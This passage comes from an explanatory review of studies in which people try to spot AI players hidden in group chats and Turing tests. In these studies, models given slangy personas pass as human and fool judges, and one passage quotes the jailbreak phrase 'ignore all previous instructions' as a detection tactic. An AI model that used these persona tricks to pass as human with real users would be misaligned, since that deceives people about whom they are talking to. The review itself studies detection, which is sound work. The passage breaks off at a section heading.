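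The regression also implies that about 70% of day 2 votes were correct in every round, when the actual rate was 86.7%. The standard error of its intercept, 0.107, is too small, because a logistic regression on 215 votes can't produce one below 0.136. Perhaps the software fitted a linear model, in which 0.467 would be a probability of 46.7% rather than log-odds, but the paper calls the model logistic. Until someone clears this up, the raw percentages are safer to use than the regression.

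### From spelling to the colour of the wall

About one vote in five was a false accusation of a classmate on day 1, and between one in seven and one in eight on day 2.

Pupils often mistakenly voted out classmates who spelled, capitalised and punctuated correctly. One said, "Kids don't use grammar when typing." Another admitted to voting out two humans in the first game, one for spamming the chat and the other for "talking like an AI". Correct grammar was a poor clue for spotting DoppelBot, because its restyling step copied each child's own habits and otherwise produced lower case and typos. A child who typed carefully could easily seem more like an AI than DoppelBot did. At least one pupil deliberately pretended to be an AI and said it was fun to trick people.

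Slang was a more complicated cue. Some pupils were unsettled when a copy used expressions that nobody had given it, such as "no cap" (meaning "I'm not lying"). But a copy could also get slang wrong. One pupil called "fam" the most obvious giveaway, since nobody had said it "in like three years".

Children can also draw opposite conclusions from the same feature. *Lilo* (2026), a study of a simulated group chat for children, reports that some children took the dramatic messages between two AI characters as evidence that the characters were real. Others thought the drama showed that the characters were AIs, and found their vocabulary too mature for children of that age.

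The DoppelBot pupils also noticed that the copies repeated themselves, announced their hobbies, and tended to answer the opening question first. One pupil was sure that the AIs couldn't accuse anybody. The drafting prompt does list accusing another player as an option, though the copies may rarely have used it.

By day 2, more pupils were setting tests instead of waiting for the copies to make a mistake. One asked what colour the wall was. The same pupil also asked a copy that was using the pupil's own name how many people were in the chat. It would answer six, though the pupils knew that only three of the players were people. Another pupil asked for a full surname, which the copies probably didn't know, since the printed prompts give only a first name and an initial.

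The wall question works because everybody in the room can see the wall and the model can't. But many walls are white, so a model could guess. Every copy also reads the whole chat, so it could wait for a child to answer and then agree. A surname is harder to guess, but a copy could repeat it once the real child had typed it. The tests would work best on a player who has to answer before anyone else does.

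One pupil told the others not to answer questions. The copies could also read this instruction, but their prompt encouraged them to respond to questions, so a player who kept answering would stand out.

Schumacher and colleagues sorted the messages from a sample of 50 rounds into categories to see how common these tactics were. A message could fall into more than one category.

| What the message does | Day 1 | Day 2 |
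|---|---|---|
| Uses information the AI doesn't have | 3.0% | 15.4% |
| Coordinates votes | 12.6% | 24.4% |
| Goes along with the group | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| Answers the opening question | 40.1% | 39.7% |
| Is irrelevant or chaotic | 37.7% | 9.0% |

The fall in chaotic messages accounts for part of the other changes, because the remaining categories then make up more of the total. Among the remaining messages, vote coordination rises only from about 20% to 27%. Messages that test the AI's knowledge rise from about 5% to 17%, so that increase holds whether or not chaotic messages are counted.

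Schumacher and colleagues describe this as a shift from language cues towards social and physical ones. The interviews partly support that description, but the message counts can't show that the children stopped using language cues, because a pupil could notice that Fish writes suspiciously long sentences and vote without typing anything about it.

The researchers also had three language models read the transcripts and label each player as human or AI. The best F1 score was 0.684, barely better than the 0.651 a program would get by calling everyone human. Schumacher and colleagues contrast this with the pupils' 86.7% and suggest that the models missed the shared context and physical cues the children used. The comparison is shaky because 86.7% is the share of votes that correctly named an AI, not an F1 score, and the pupils only had to name one suspect at a time. The two researchers who reached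 92% also worked from transcripts, without the physical cues, so the text held enough evidence for an experienced human reader, but the models failed to use it.

### Voting as a group

A majority vote rewards agreement, and Schumacher and colleagues warn that some pupils may have followed the group instead of judging for themselves. If one child decides that Snake is an AI and convinces the other two, the game records three correct votes or three false accusations based on one child's judgment. The 215 votes are therefore weaker evidence than 215 independent judgments would be, as is also true of the answers in the Mafia games.

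But following others doesn't have to make a group less accurate. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, found that people identified machine-written paragraphs significantly better in groups than alone. Discussion was harder for the pupils, because the AIs were in the chat and could argue about whom to vote for, but it probably still helped, particularly because each child knew for certain about a different copy.

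The children were also more suspicious than they would be in an ordinary chat, and no adults played the game for comparison. Their scores don't show that children are better than the adult Mafia players at identifying AI, because the adults faced different models and no AI in their games was pretending to be them.

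## Group conversations with hidden AI participants

The pupils playing DoppelBot knew that half the players were AIs. In an ordinary group chat, nobody has a secret role and people may have no idea how many of the others are AIs. Two studies have tested that situation. People in TuringHotel, a set of three-minute group chats, were 72.1% accurate, while students who discussed politics with AI accounts for several days were 42% accurate. In both studies, though, a judge who called everyone an AI would probably have been right a little over 70% of the time.

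### Three minutes in the Turing Hotel

Di Maio and colleagues ran TuringHotel with 17 people and 19 AI agents, which used four freely available language models. A program called the RoomManager puts four waiting participants in a room, renames them A, B, C and D, and relays their messages without setting a topic. When time is up, it prompts them to identify who was human, then sends them back to wait for a new room. The AIs get the same prompt because the program has no record of who is human.

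The AI agents had little help in passing as people. The printed system prompts all identify the model as an AI assistant, and none mentions the test. One adds "You are lazy", another calls for empathy, and a third describes a 62-year-old librarian who writes formally and provides summaries, timelines and references. The agents did wait a set number of seconds, plus a random extra delay, before posting.

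The AIs' messages were easy to tell apart from people's by measurement. People averaged 5.3 words per message, similar to the Mafia players, while the AIs averaged more than three times that. The AIs also sent about 3.5 times as many messages. If that figure is per participant, as Di Maio and colleagues seem to mean, an average AI wrote more than ten times as many words as an average person. In most rooms, the AIs sent between 60% and 95% of the messages. People made about twice as many spelling errors as the AIs.

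The human judges made many mistakes with every model. Their accuracy ranged from 0.641 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.741 for gpt-oss-20b. Model size had no clear effect, since the largest of the four models was the easiest to spot and the second largest was the hardest. Qwen2.5-14B also made the most spelling errors of any model, nearly as many as people did, which may have made it harder to spot.

Long messages didn't make much difference to accuracy either. A model called Dolphin wrote messages about twice as long as the other models' messages, and people were not noticeably better at spotting it. Di Maio and colleagues suggest that Dolphin's training made it wordy. For the Dolphin agent that had the librarian prompt, the prompt is a likelier cause because it asks for "richly contextual" writing. The researchers gave different models different prompts, so nobody can separate the model's effect from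 the prompt's.

Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing. They had probably read more chatbot output than most people, so a more typical group might do worse.

### What an accuracy of 0.721 means

Di Maio and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.721, a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.658 for the human judges, but they give conflicting descriptions of the scoring.

In the text, Di Maio and colleagues apply the all-or-nothing rule, under which chance is 0.125. An accuracy of 0.721 would then be outstanding, with a chance-corrected score of 0.68. The AI judges' accuracy of 0.469 would also be well above chance, with a corrected score of 0.39, yet the paper describes those judges as poor. The rule also doesn't fit well with reporting accuracy for each model, because a room can hold several models and one wrong label would make the answer count as wrong for all of them. It seems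 more likely that they marked each label separately, in which case coin-flipping would score 0.5.

The other conflict is over what precision and recall refer to. In the text, "human" is the positive class, so both scores measure how well the judges found the humans, but a figure caption gives "AI" as the positive class, which would make them measure how well the judges found the AIs.

The choice matters because readers can calculate the mix of humans and AIs from the three figures together. A precision of 0.500 means that half of the positive labels were wrong, so there were as many false positives as true positives. The judges' errors were the false positives plus the positive cases they missed, so the number of errors equals the true positives plus the missed cases, which is the total number of positive cases. Accuracy was 0.721, so errors made up 27.9% of all labels, and the same share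 of the participants being judged belonged to the positive class.

With "human" as the positive class, 1,000 labels would divide like this:

| | Judge answered "human" | Judge answered "AI" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really human | 184 | 95 | 279 |
| Really AI | 184 | 537 | 721 |

A judge who always answered "AI" would get 721 labels right out of 1,000, exactly the accuracy that the people achieved. The possible readings compare as follows:

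| Scoring | What 0.721 would mean | Always answering "AI" would score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole room must be right | 72.1% of answers had no mistake | The share of answers in which the judge was the only human (not reported) |
| Each label counts, "human" is positive | 72.1% of labels were right, and 27.9% of those judged were human | 72.1% |
| Each label counts, "AI" is positive | 72.1% of labels were right, and 27.9% of those judged were AIs | 27.9% |

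The message counts suggest that "human" was the positive class. If only 27.9% of the judged participants had been AIs, a typical room would have held one AI and three people. Even at 3.5 times the human rate, that AI would have sent only 54% of the messages, less than the 60% to 95% that Di Maio and colleagues report for most rooms.

One detail in the table of 1,000 labels points the other way. The judges are right about 537 of the 721 AIs, or 74.5%, which is slightly above the best result for any single model, 74.1%. An average can't be higher than its highest part. If "AI" were the positive class, the judges would have found 65.8% of the AIs, which falls within the range for the four models. The published figures may be averages over rooms instead of one pooled count, in which case the whole derivation is only approximate. The raw counts would resolve the question.

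The table suggests that people learned something from the chats, even though they were only as accurate as a judge who always answers "AI". They called 66% of the humans human, but only 25% of the AIs. Their accuracy suffered because they labelled 37% of participants human when only 28% were. The mix of humans and AIs can be adjusted for by averaging the share of humans labelled correctly and the share of AIs labelled correctly. This gives 70%, whichever class is treated as positive, while coin-flipping and always giving the same answer both score 50%. The corresponding chance-corrected score is 0.40, so people were clearly better than chance but far from reliable. The precision of that estimate is unclear because Di Maio and colleagues don't report the number of rooms or answers.

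A fixed line-up would avoid most of these difficulties. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes an online chat between two people and one chatbot, where each person uses a slider to accuse one of the other two. A random accusation is right half the time, and nobody can gain by accusing everyone.

### AI judges in the same rooms

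The AI agents in TuringHotel were worse judges than the people. Their accuracy was 0.469, slightly worse than coin-flipping if each label counted separately. They labelled too many participants as human, and their results were similar whichever model they were judging.

The figures 0.469 and 0.721 are not quite comparable, because judges don't label themselves, so human and AI judges face different mixes of humans and AIs. In a room of two humans and two AIs, each human judges one human and two AIs, while each AI judges two humans and one AI. A human judge who always answered "AI" would be right 67% of the time, and an AI judge who did the same would be right 33% of the time.

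This probably doesn't explain the AI judges' poor score, because their habit of answering "human" should have raised it in a room like that. The habit would have lowered their score in rooms with three or four AIs, but Di Maio and colleagues don't report how many such rooms there were.

These results also come from small models with no special preparation for judging, and at least one had instructions to be lazy. They are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do if told to study the chat carefully. The language models that read DoppelBot transcripts didn't do well either.

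### Several days on a social network

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) gave students four days per round to form an opinion, compared with three minutes in TuringHotel. The researchers set up a private copy of the social network Mastodon with 30 AI accounts, made by running ten personas on each of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Twenty-six students took part over three rounds and completed 36 survey forms, because some joined two rounds.

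Twice a day, the researchers posted a news item about world politics. Students had two hours to reply and then argued with the other accounts, knowing that some were AIs but not how many. At the end of each round, they ticked every account they believed to be a bot and could look back through the discussion as they did so.

Each student wrote as one of the ten personas, using the same prompt wording the AIs were given. Radivojevic and colleagues modelled most of the personas on accounts involved in political influence campaigns, such as a fake American journalist run by Russian intelligence. One persona was a seven-year-old Syrian girl who writes about world events in a polished, almost scripted style. A student playing her would have had trouble sounding natural, and anyone could reasonably have taken her account for a bot. Assigning personas removes many of the personal details that help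 people recognise each other in ordinary chats.

Radivojevic and colleagues found that students classified accounts correctly 42% of the time. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* (2024), a summary for the public, reports this as an error rate of 58% and quotes Brenner as saying that "we can't detect them". Any account a student didn't tick counted as a "human" answer, and the students ticked few accounts, so these figures don't by themselves show that the students were worse at detecting AI than someone flipping a coin.

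The counts behind the 42% aren't in the text, but the precision, recall and accuracy reported for each model fit one set of counts almost exactly:

| | Ticked as a bot | Not ticked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accounts | 245 | 835 | 1,080 |
| Human accounts | 39 | 399 | 438 |

These counts give an overall accuracy of 42.4%. The paper gives a false negative rate of 55%, although students found only 21% to 25% of the accounts run by each model. The two figures are compatible because the 55% is a share of all answers. The 835 missed AI accounts make up 77% of the AI accounts.

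The students found only about 23% of the AIs, but they rarely accused a human. Of their 284 ticks, 245 (86%) were correct, compared with the 71% expected from ticking at random. The average form had about eight ticks, seven of them correct. A student who ticked every account would have found all the AIs but also accused every human, and only 71% of the ticks would have been correct.

The total of 1,080 may also be wrong. It equals 36 × 30, as if every student had judged all 30 AI accounts, but according to the paper, each form covered a random half of the accounts. If the researchers counted the other half as "not ticked", the students' real performance was much better: they found 45% of the AI accounts they were asked about, accused 18% of the humans and had an overall accuracy of 56%. Radivojevic and colleagues promised to release the survey responses, which should show whether this happened.

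The model running an account made little difference to whether students identified it. The models' F1 scores differed by at most 5.2 points, but the personas' scores differed by 46. Students were best at identifying a cheerful influencer trying to rouse young voters. They were worst at identifying a journalist who jokes about pop figures and punctuation, and a young woman who argues, sometimes aggressively, about politics and the environment. Each persona had only three AI accounts per round, so one odd account could have greatly affected a persona's score. Still, it makes sense that the persona would matter more than the model when every post has to be under 280 characters.

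Students said they looked for replies with the same rigid structure, perfect grammar, too many emojis and hashtags, and odd words or analogies. Repetition may have been hard for the AIs to avoid because they kept no memory of earlier conversations.

### Reading a discussion without joining it

In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed threads from the Mastodon experiment to 1,095 people who had not taken part. Each person read the first five replies in two threads and selected those that seemed to come from bots. Their accuracy was also 42%.

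The match could easily be a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that talking to the other accounts gives no advantage. The students had judged whole accounts after days of discussion, while the readers judged single posts, and the proportion of bots may not have been the same in the two surveys. The readers also did badly at labelling whole threads. Fifty-four of them labelled all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, when coin-flipping would have produced about 66.

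Readers also felt less comfortable with posts they thought were AI-written. The researchers link this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people may feel at something almost human. However, readers rated their comfort after deciding which posts came from bots, so the unease could have come from that decision.

Judging a whole conversation may be easier. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), AI wrote entire Reddit discussions, and participants failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases. If each choice was between one human and one AI thread, their accuracy was 61%, or 0.22 after correcting for chance. Longer threads didn't significantly improve it. Many participants noticed that the AI threads were too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing. In a mixed thread, a reader has to look for these signs in each speaker, often from one or two posts.

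### The AI contestant in *The Circle*

The best-known case of people trying to identify an AI in their group is the sixth season of Netflix's reality show *The Circle* (2024), in which none of them succeeded. Contestants live in separate apartments, communicate only through a chat app, and may pretend to be someone else. One of the nine players was a chatbot posing as Max, a 26-year-old veterinary intern with a dog.

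The others learned at the end of the second episode that one player was an AI. According to Netflix Life's *The Circle season 6 episodes 1-4 recap*, they then had to tell a joke, react to a meme and show critical thinking to prove that they were human. None of these tasks required knowledge of a shared room, as the useful wall-colour question in DoppelBot did. The players ranked one another from most to least human, and the winner, Myles, earned the right to remove the player he thought was the AI.

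Before Myles, an AI engineer, chose whom to remove, everyone else named a suspect. Four of the seven other humans named Steffi, a medium who was playing as herself, and so did Max, the AI. The other three humans named Paul or Kyle. Myles then removed Steffi, as TVLine's *The Circle's AI Contestant Is Giving Us A Fascinating Glimpse* reports. The producers revealed Max's identity in the next episode.

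None of the eight humans picked Max, the AI, but eight random guesses would all miss him about a third of the time ((7/8)⁸ ≈ 34%), because each human had eight other players to choose from. The players also heard one another's suspicions, so their guesses were not independent.

Human impostors probably made the AI harder to find. Paul, another leading suspect, was a woman named Caress playing as her younger brother. An evasive or inconsistent answer could come from a person hiding their identity, which players of *The Circle* expect.

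Max also had human help. The producers told The Daily Beast that they typed each incoming message into the chatbot and asked it for a reply. According to Netflix, they stepped in when its language became flat or too formal, with reminders such as "You're 26 and you're Gen Z". They also gave Max a real comedian's photograph to avoid suspicion.

Even so, Max had an awkward moment in the fourth episode, when Myles asked the chatbot to help question Paul in a group chat. It wished Myles luck with his AI hunt, signed off with a joke and left. The Daily Beast describes Myles and Paul as puzzled, but neither named Max when it was time to choose.

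## Turing-test games with one judge

In a Turing test, one judge asks the questions and decides alone, whereas contestants on *The Circle* heard one another's suspicions before naming a suspect. The result furthest below chance comes from a Turing test, even though the judge's only task is to find the machine, which should make detection easier than in a group game. Judges had to choose between a person and GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model instructed to write like a slangy young introvert. They identified the AI correctly in only 27% of games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

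### Turing's game and the two-party version

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that the judge questions two hidden witnesses by text, a machine that tries to pass as human and a person who tries to help the judge. Turing predicted that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

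Some later writers turned this prediction into a pass mark, so a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, call that threshold arbitrary and prefer the chance level of 50%. They ran the two-party version, with a single witness and a five-minute chat, and recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%.

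GPT-4 passes by the 50% standard, but the paper's title overstates the result. The judges called real people human significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They correctly labelled 67% of the people and 46% of the GPT-4 witnesses, an average of 56.5%, or 0.13 after correcting for chance.

The three-party version removes this ambiguity because the judge knows that exactly one witness is human. A general leaning towards answering "human" or "AI" makes no difference, and the judge can compare the two witnesses. Jones and Bergen expected this version to be harder for the machine. In earlier three-party tests, judges had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

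### Two minutes with a stranger

The largest two-party test is an online game that AI21 Labs launched in 2023. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report in *Human or Not?* that more than 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall, 73% of those with a human partner and 60% of those with a bot.

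Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% as not much higher than chance, which understates how well the players did. Players gave the label "bot" to 60% of the bots but only 27% of the humans. Averaging their 60% accuracy on bots and 73% accuracy on humans gives 66.5%, or a chance-corrected score of 0.33, not far below the 0.40 estimated for TuringHotel. The overall accuracy of 68% implies that roughly 62% of the guesses were about human partners, so a player who always answered "human" would have scored about 62%.

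Several design choices made it easier for the bots to pass as human. Neither side could send two messages in a row, so a bot did not have to decide when to speak, which was a large part of the Mafia agent's task. Messages were limited to 100 characters, which hid chatbots' usual wordiness. Players had 20 seconds to write each message and typically sent four or five in a game, so they had little chance to pursue a careful line of questions. The program delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing.

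The bots had personas too. One prompt describes Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who is witty and sassy, makes spelling mistakes, never uses capitals and is bad at maths. Other prompts gave the bot a far-fetched story, such as being the player's future self. Some included the local weather and that day's news so the bot could answer questions about current events. The program could also make a bot leave the chat if the player "offended" it.

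Jannai and colleagues give success rates for players who behaved in particular ways. Several of these look like good tactics until the two kinds of partner are set side by side:

| What the player did | Correct about humans | Correct about bots | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 60% | 66.5% |
| Was overly polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 66.6% |
| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 67.6% |
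| Used phrases typical of an AI | 80.5% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| Asked for things an AI would refuse | 74.8% | 64.9% | 69.9% |

Polite players recognised more humans only because they guessed "human" more often, which also made them miss more bots. Rude players and those who made forbidden requests were better at identifying both humans and bots, though only by about three points on average. These are correlations, and people who think of asking for something illegal may know more about chatbots.

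Rudeness also made both humans and bots seem more human. Partners recognised rude humans as human 86.7% of the time and overly polite ones only 69.2% of the time, and they caught only 52.1% of vulgar bots. Typos misled players too. In 26,000 chats with bots where someone commented on spelling, players identified the bot 54.7% of the time, probably because many took an error as proof of a human.

Some humans made the task harder by posing as bots. "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in human messages, although partners still recognised 75.3% of the people who wrote like this as humans. Other players tried to prove they were human by mentioning the game's background colour or the time left on the clock, which works like the wall-colour question in DoppelBot.

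With 10 million guesses, random error is negligible, but the most enthusiastic players may dominate the totals, because people chose to take part, could play as often as they liked and saw a running count of their correct guesses. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and the published rates combine the results for all of them.

### One person and one AI, side by side

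The most informative test is the three-party one in Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the data for the first two experiments in April 2025 and published the final paper in May 2026. The first experiment had 126 psychology undergraduates from UC San Diego, and the second had 158 people from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness.

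The judge saw two chats on a split screen and had up to five minutes to question both witnesses, who could not see each other's chats. Each side could send one message at a time, with a limit of 300 characters, and the AI's replies arrived after a short delay. The judge then picked the human and gave a confidence rating and a reason. A typical game had eight messages in total, so the judges had very little evidence.

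Two of the AI systems, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each played with and without a persona prompt, which tells a model to write as a particular kind of person. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human, followed by the judges' detection rate for both groups combined.

| AI witness | Fooled undergraduates | Fooled Prolific judges | Detection rate, both groups | Chance-corrected score |
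|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% of 107 | 75.5% of 147 | 27.2% | −0.46 |
| Llama, persona | 45.4% of 108 | 64.7% of 139 | 43.7% | −0.13 |
| Llama, no persona | 26.4% of 53 | 47.1% of 70 | 61.8% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% of 65 | 42.1% of 76 | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| ELIZA | 18.3% of 60 | 27.4% of 73 | 76.7% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% of 54 | 25.4% of 71 | 78.4% | 0.57 |

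ELIZA, a 1960s program, was included as a control. If the judges had chosen at random, every system would have scored about 50%, and a "pass" would have meant nothing. Most judges correctly identified ELIZA as the machine, so they were paying attention. But almost a quarter judged it to be the human instead of the real person, and some explained that an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic.

Adding a persona to the prompt raised the share of judges GPT-4.5 fooled from 35% to 73%. The basic prompt already included recent news, the instructions given to human participants, and a statement that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The persona version added an instruction to be a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With only the basic prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA.

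Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The results in the table come from new games, so luck in that selection didn't inflate them, but they describe one of the best combinations the researchers found. An ordinary chatbot with an ordinary prompt would probably do much worse. GPT-4o came last, but it had no persona here, so its rank is weak evidence of what the model can do. In an earlier two-party test, it passed as human 77% of the time with a persona.

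The 27.2% detection rate for GPT-4.5 with a persona is much more reliable than the detection rates from the group games. Each judge met a given AI at most once and decided without hearing anyone else, so the 254 verdicts are close to independent. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 33%.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific judges against all six systems. It may have helped that they shared a campus with the human witnesses and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Most of them still picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human over a fellow student.

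Judges still couldn't reliably identify GPT-5 or Llama when they had more time. In a third experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games that lasted 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 fooled the judges in 59.3% of its 150 games, Llama with the persona in 55.6% of 151, and ELIZA in 16.8% of 95. Llama's rate with Prolific judges in the five-minute games was 64.7%, so the extra time may have helped a little, but the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5's lower rate compared with GPT-4.5 could be due to the model, the time or both.

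### What the judges asked, and why they decided as they did

Judges most often made small talk, in 61% of the five-minute games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested the witness's awareness of its surroundings in 13%, and asked knowledge or reasoning questions in only 12%.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override the model's prompt. Few judges did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of writing about what it feels like to be in love.

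In their two-party test, however, judges who asked about human experiences had been right 75% of the time, one of the better results for any approach. The models may have improved at answering such questions, but the mix of witnesses was also different, and judges choose their questions partly in response to what a witness has already written. For example, judges in the two-party test who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but they may well have made the accusation because they had already spotted the AI.

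The judges' reasons were mostly about the witness's manner. In the three-party games, 27% of the reasons concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or "humanly" language, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many judges gave only a feeling as their reason. Judges were most accurate when they cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or a gap in the witness's knowledge. A witness who doesn't know something that any AI would know is apparently likely to be human.

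### How judges can do worse than guessing

If judges couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would be right about half the time. They were right in only 27% of 254 games, which is far too low to be bad luck, and reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. The judges must have noticed a difference between the two witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Some simple algebra helps here. Suppose a share *r* of judges notice a difference and read it correctly, a share *w* notice one and read it the wrong way round, and the rest guess. The detection rate is then

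*r* + (1 − *r* − *w*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*r* − *w*) / 2.

For a rate of 27.2%, *w* has to exceed *r* by about 0.46, so under this simplification at least 46% of the judges were misreading a real difference. By the same formula, a rate of 50% doesn't prove that nobody can see a difference, because correct and mistaken readings could cancel out. The chance-level result for the larger model in the Mafia games therefore doesn't prove it either.

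Jones and Bergen argue that judges misread witnesses because they compare each one with their own idea of how humans and AIs write. If judges expect an AI to be formal, polite and correct, a casual, slangy persona will look more human than a person who types normally. Nobody told the human witnesses to act like an introverted 19-year-old, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if someone had. So the 27% depends on the human witnesses as well as on the AI.

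The human and AI chats certainly differed in their text. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) report in *Inverse Turing Bench* that a commercial AI detector picked out the human chat in 89% of 557 pairs from the same experiments. Models can also misread cues in this way. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 which of two written answers was human, and found that it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually the AI's.

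### A Finnish replication

The clearest evidence of misreading comes from a test in Finnish with a newer model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that judges would beat GPT-5.2 because the training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written standard. The prediction failed, as 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way in 36 games played in May 2026.

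Each participant judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. The judge sent each question to both witnesses, and the two answers appeared together, so response times could not reveal which witness was the AI. The program also prompted the model to match the length of the human's answer. Games had no time limit, and judges had to ask at least three questions. Segersven and Henttonen had asked the model to write its own persona prompt, so that its success would depend less on their skill at writing one. The resulting prompt describes a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets things and uses everyday expressions.

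The judges explained their choice after every question, which shows where they went wrong. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, in 23 judgements. Only 2 of those were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other told the child not to stress about other people's opinions, leaving out a comma and using a casual verb form, and the judge chose it as the human's.

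Of all 178 judgements, 66 were correct and 70 incorrect. Without the 23 based on colloquial language, 64 would have been correct and 55 incorrect. Judgements based on the known limits of language models did best, and those based on personal memories, tastes and feelings were also more often correct than incorrect. The overall result seems to have been nearly even because one very misleading cue offset the useful ones.

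Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the model passed because the final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance. With only 36 games, such a result is easy to get. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is roughly 35% to 68%, so Finnish judges might be moderately good at identifying the model or as badly misled as some of the American judges.

### How far this carries over to a group game

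In both a Turing test and a mixed deduction game, people chat by text with strangers, know that an AI is present and have to look for it. Text probably makes the AI harder to identify, since the human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, correctly labelled 84% of the conversations that involved a machine.

A Turing-test judge has no other players to consult, so nobody can talk her into a false accusation or point out a clue she has missed. If half of the judges in San Diego took slang as a sign of a human, the other half could not challenge them. In DoppelBot, by contrast, a pupil who recognised her own copy could tell the others.

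Unlike the Mafia players, the judge also has no other task, and the human witness is trying to help her rather than lying to her. Both differences should make the AI easier to detect, so the low rates are even more striking.

An accused AI in Mafia can stay silent until the others move on, but a witness in a Turing test has to answer because the judge is waiting and there are only two witnesses. The strict turns do help the AI, since it doesn't have to time its messages in a busy chat. The private chats, however, prevent it from imitating what the human says, as a DoppelBot copy could.

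The 27% can't be applied directly to a larger group, but it can be roughly converted. If a judge is equally ready to accuse any human, and each human has a weight of 1, a detection rate of 27% in a two-way choice gives the AI a weight of about 0.37, because 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.27. With six humans and one AI to choose from, the AI would receive 0.37 / 6.37, or about 6% of accusations, compared with 14.3% by chance. This assumes that the persona works as well in a group as it does against one person. It might not, since a lone slangy teenager among seven middle-aged people could be the first player anyone suspects.

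## An AI impersonating a friend

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge has to tell which of two players is a particular friend, rather than which is human, as in a Turing test. When a language model imitated one of the researchers, his friends picked the real man in 13 of 20 games, which is too few games to rule out guessing. The friends didn't know that an AI was playing, so their choices measure how well they recognised him, not how well they could spot a machine.

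### How the game works

Three people who know one another share a text chat. One is the interrogator, one is the target, who chats as usual, and one is the impersonator, who pretends to be the target. The target and the impersonator appear as X and Y. The interrogator knows the target's name and has to say whether X or Y is the target, so chance level is 50%.

The three discuss an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes. Players who ask personal questions unrelated to the topic forfeit that round's prize. Without this rule, the interrogator could ask what the target gave her for her last birthday. Because everyone shares a room, the impersonator can read the target's messages and copy them.

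### How well friends recognise each other

The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people and no AI. Each person took each role once, which made 30 rounds. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of them, or 56.7% (95% confidence interval 39% to 73%). The chance-corrected score is 0.13, and the result is consistent with random guessing. Interrogators who guessed wrong were still 72% sure on average, compared with 86% for those who guessed right.

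Being close friends didn't reliably help. The closest group got all three rounds wrong, while the next two closest groups got all three right. The knowledge that helps close friends spot an impersonator also helps a close friend playing the impersonator decide what to imitate.

In interviews afterwards, players described three kinds of signal:

- **Writing style**, such as word choice, punctuation, typos and emojis.
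- **Personality**, such as humour or sympathy. One player made a point of showing sympathy for the elephant.
- **Biography**, such as a biology student's use of terms from the subject.

Wellyanto and colleagues split these into 12 finer signals and found that most groups relied on four: word choice, typing habits such as emojis and odd spellings, how conscientious a player seemed, and how outgoing. Players rarely mentioned response speed. The researchers didn't check which signals led to correct answers, so the signals players relied on may not be the ones that work.

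### How the system imitates one man

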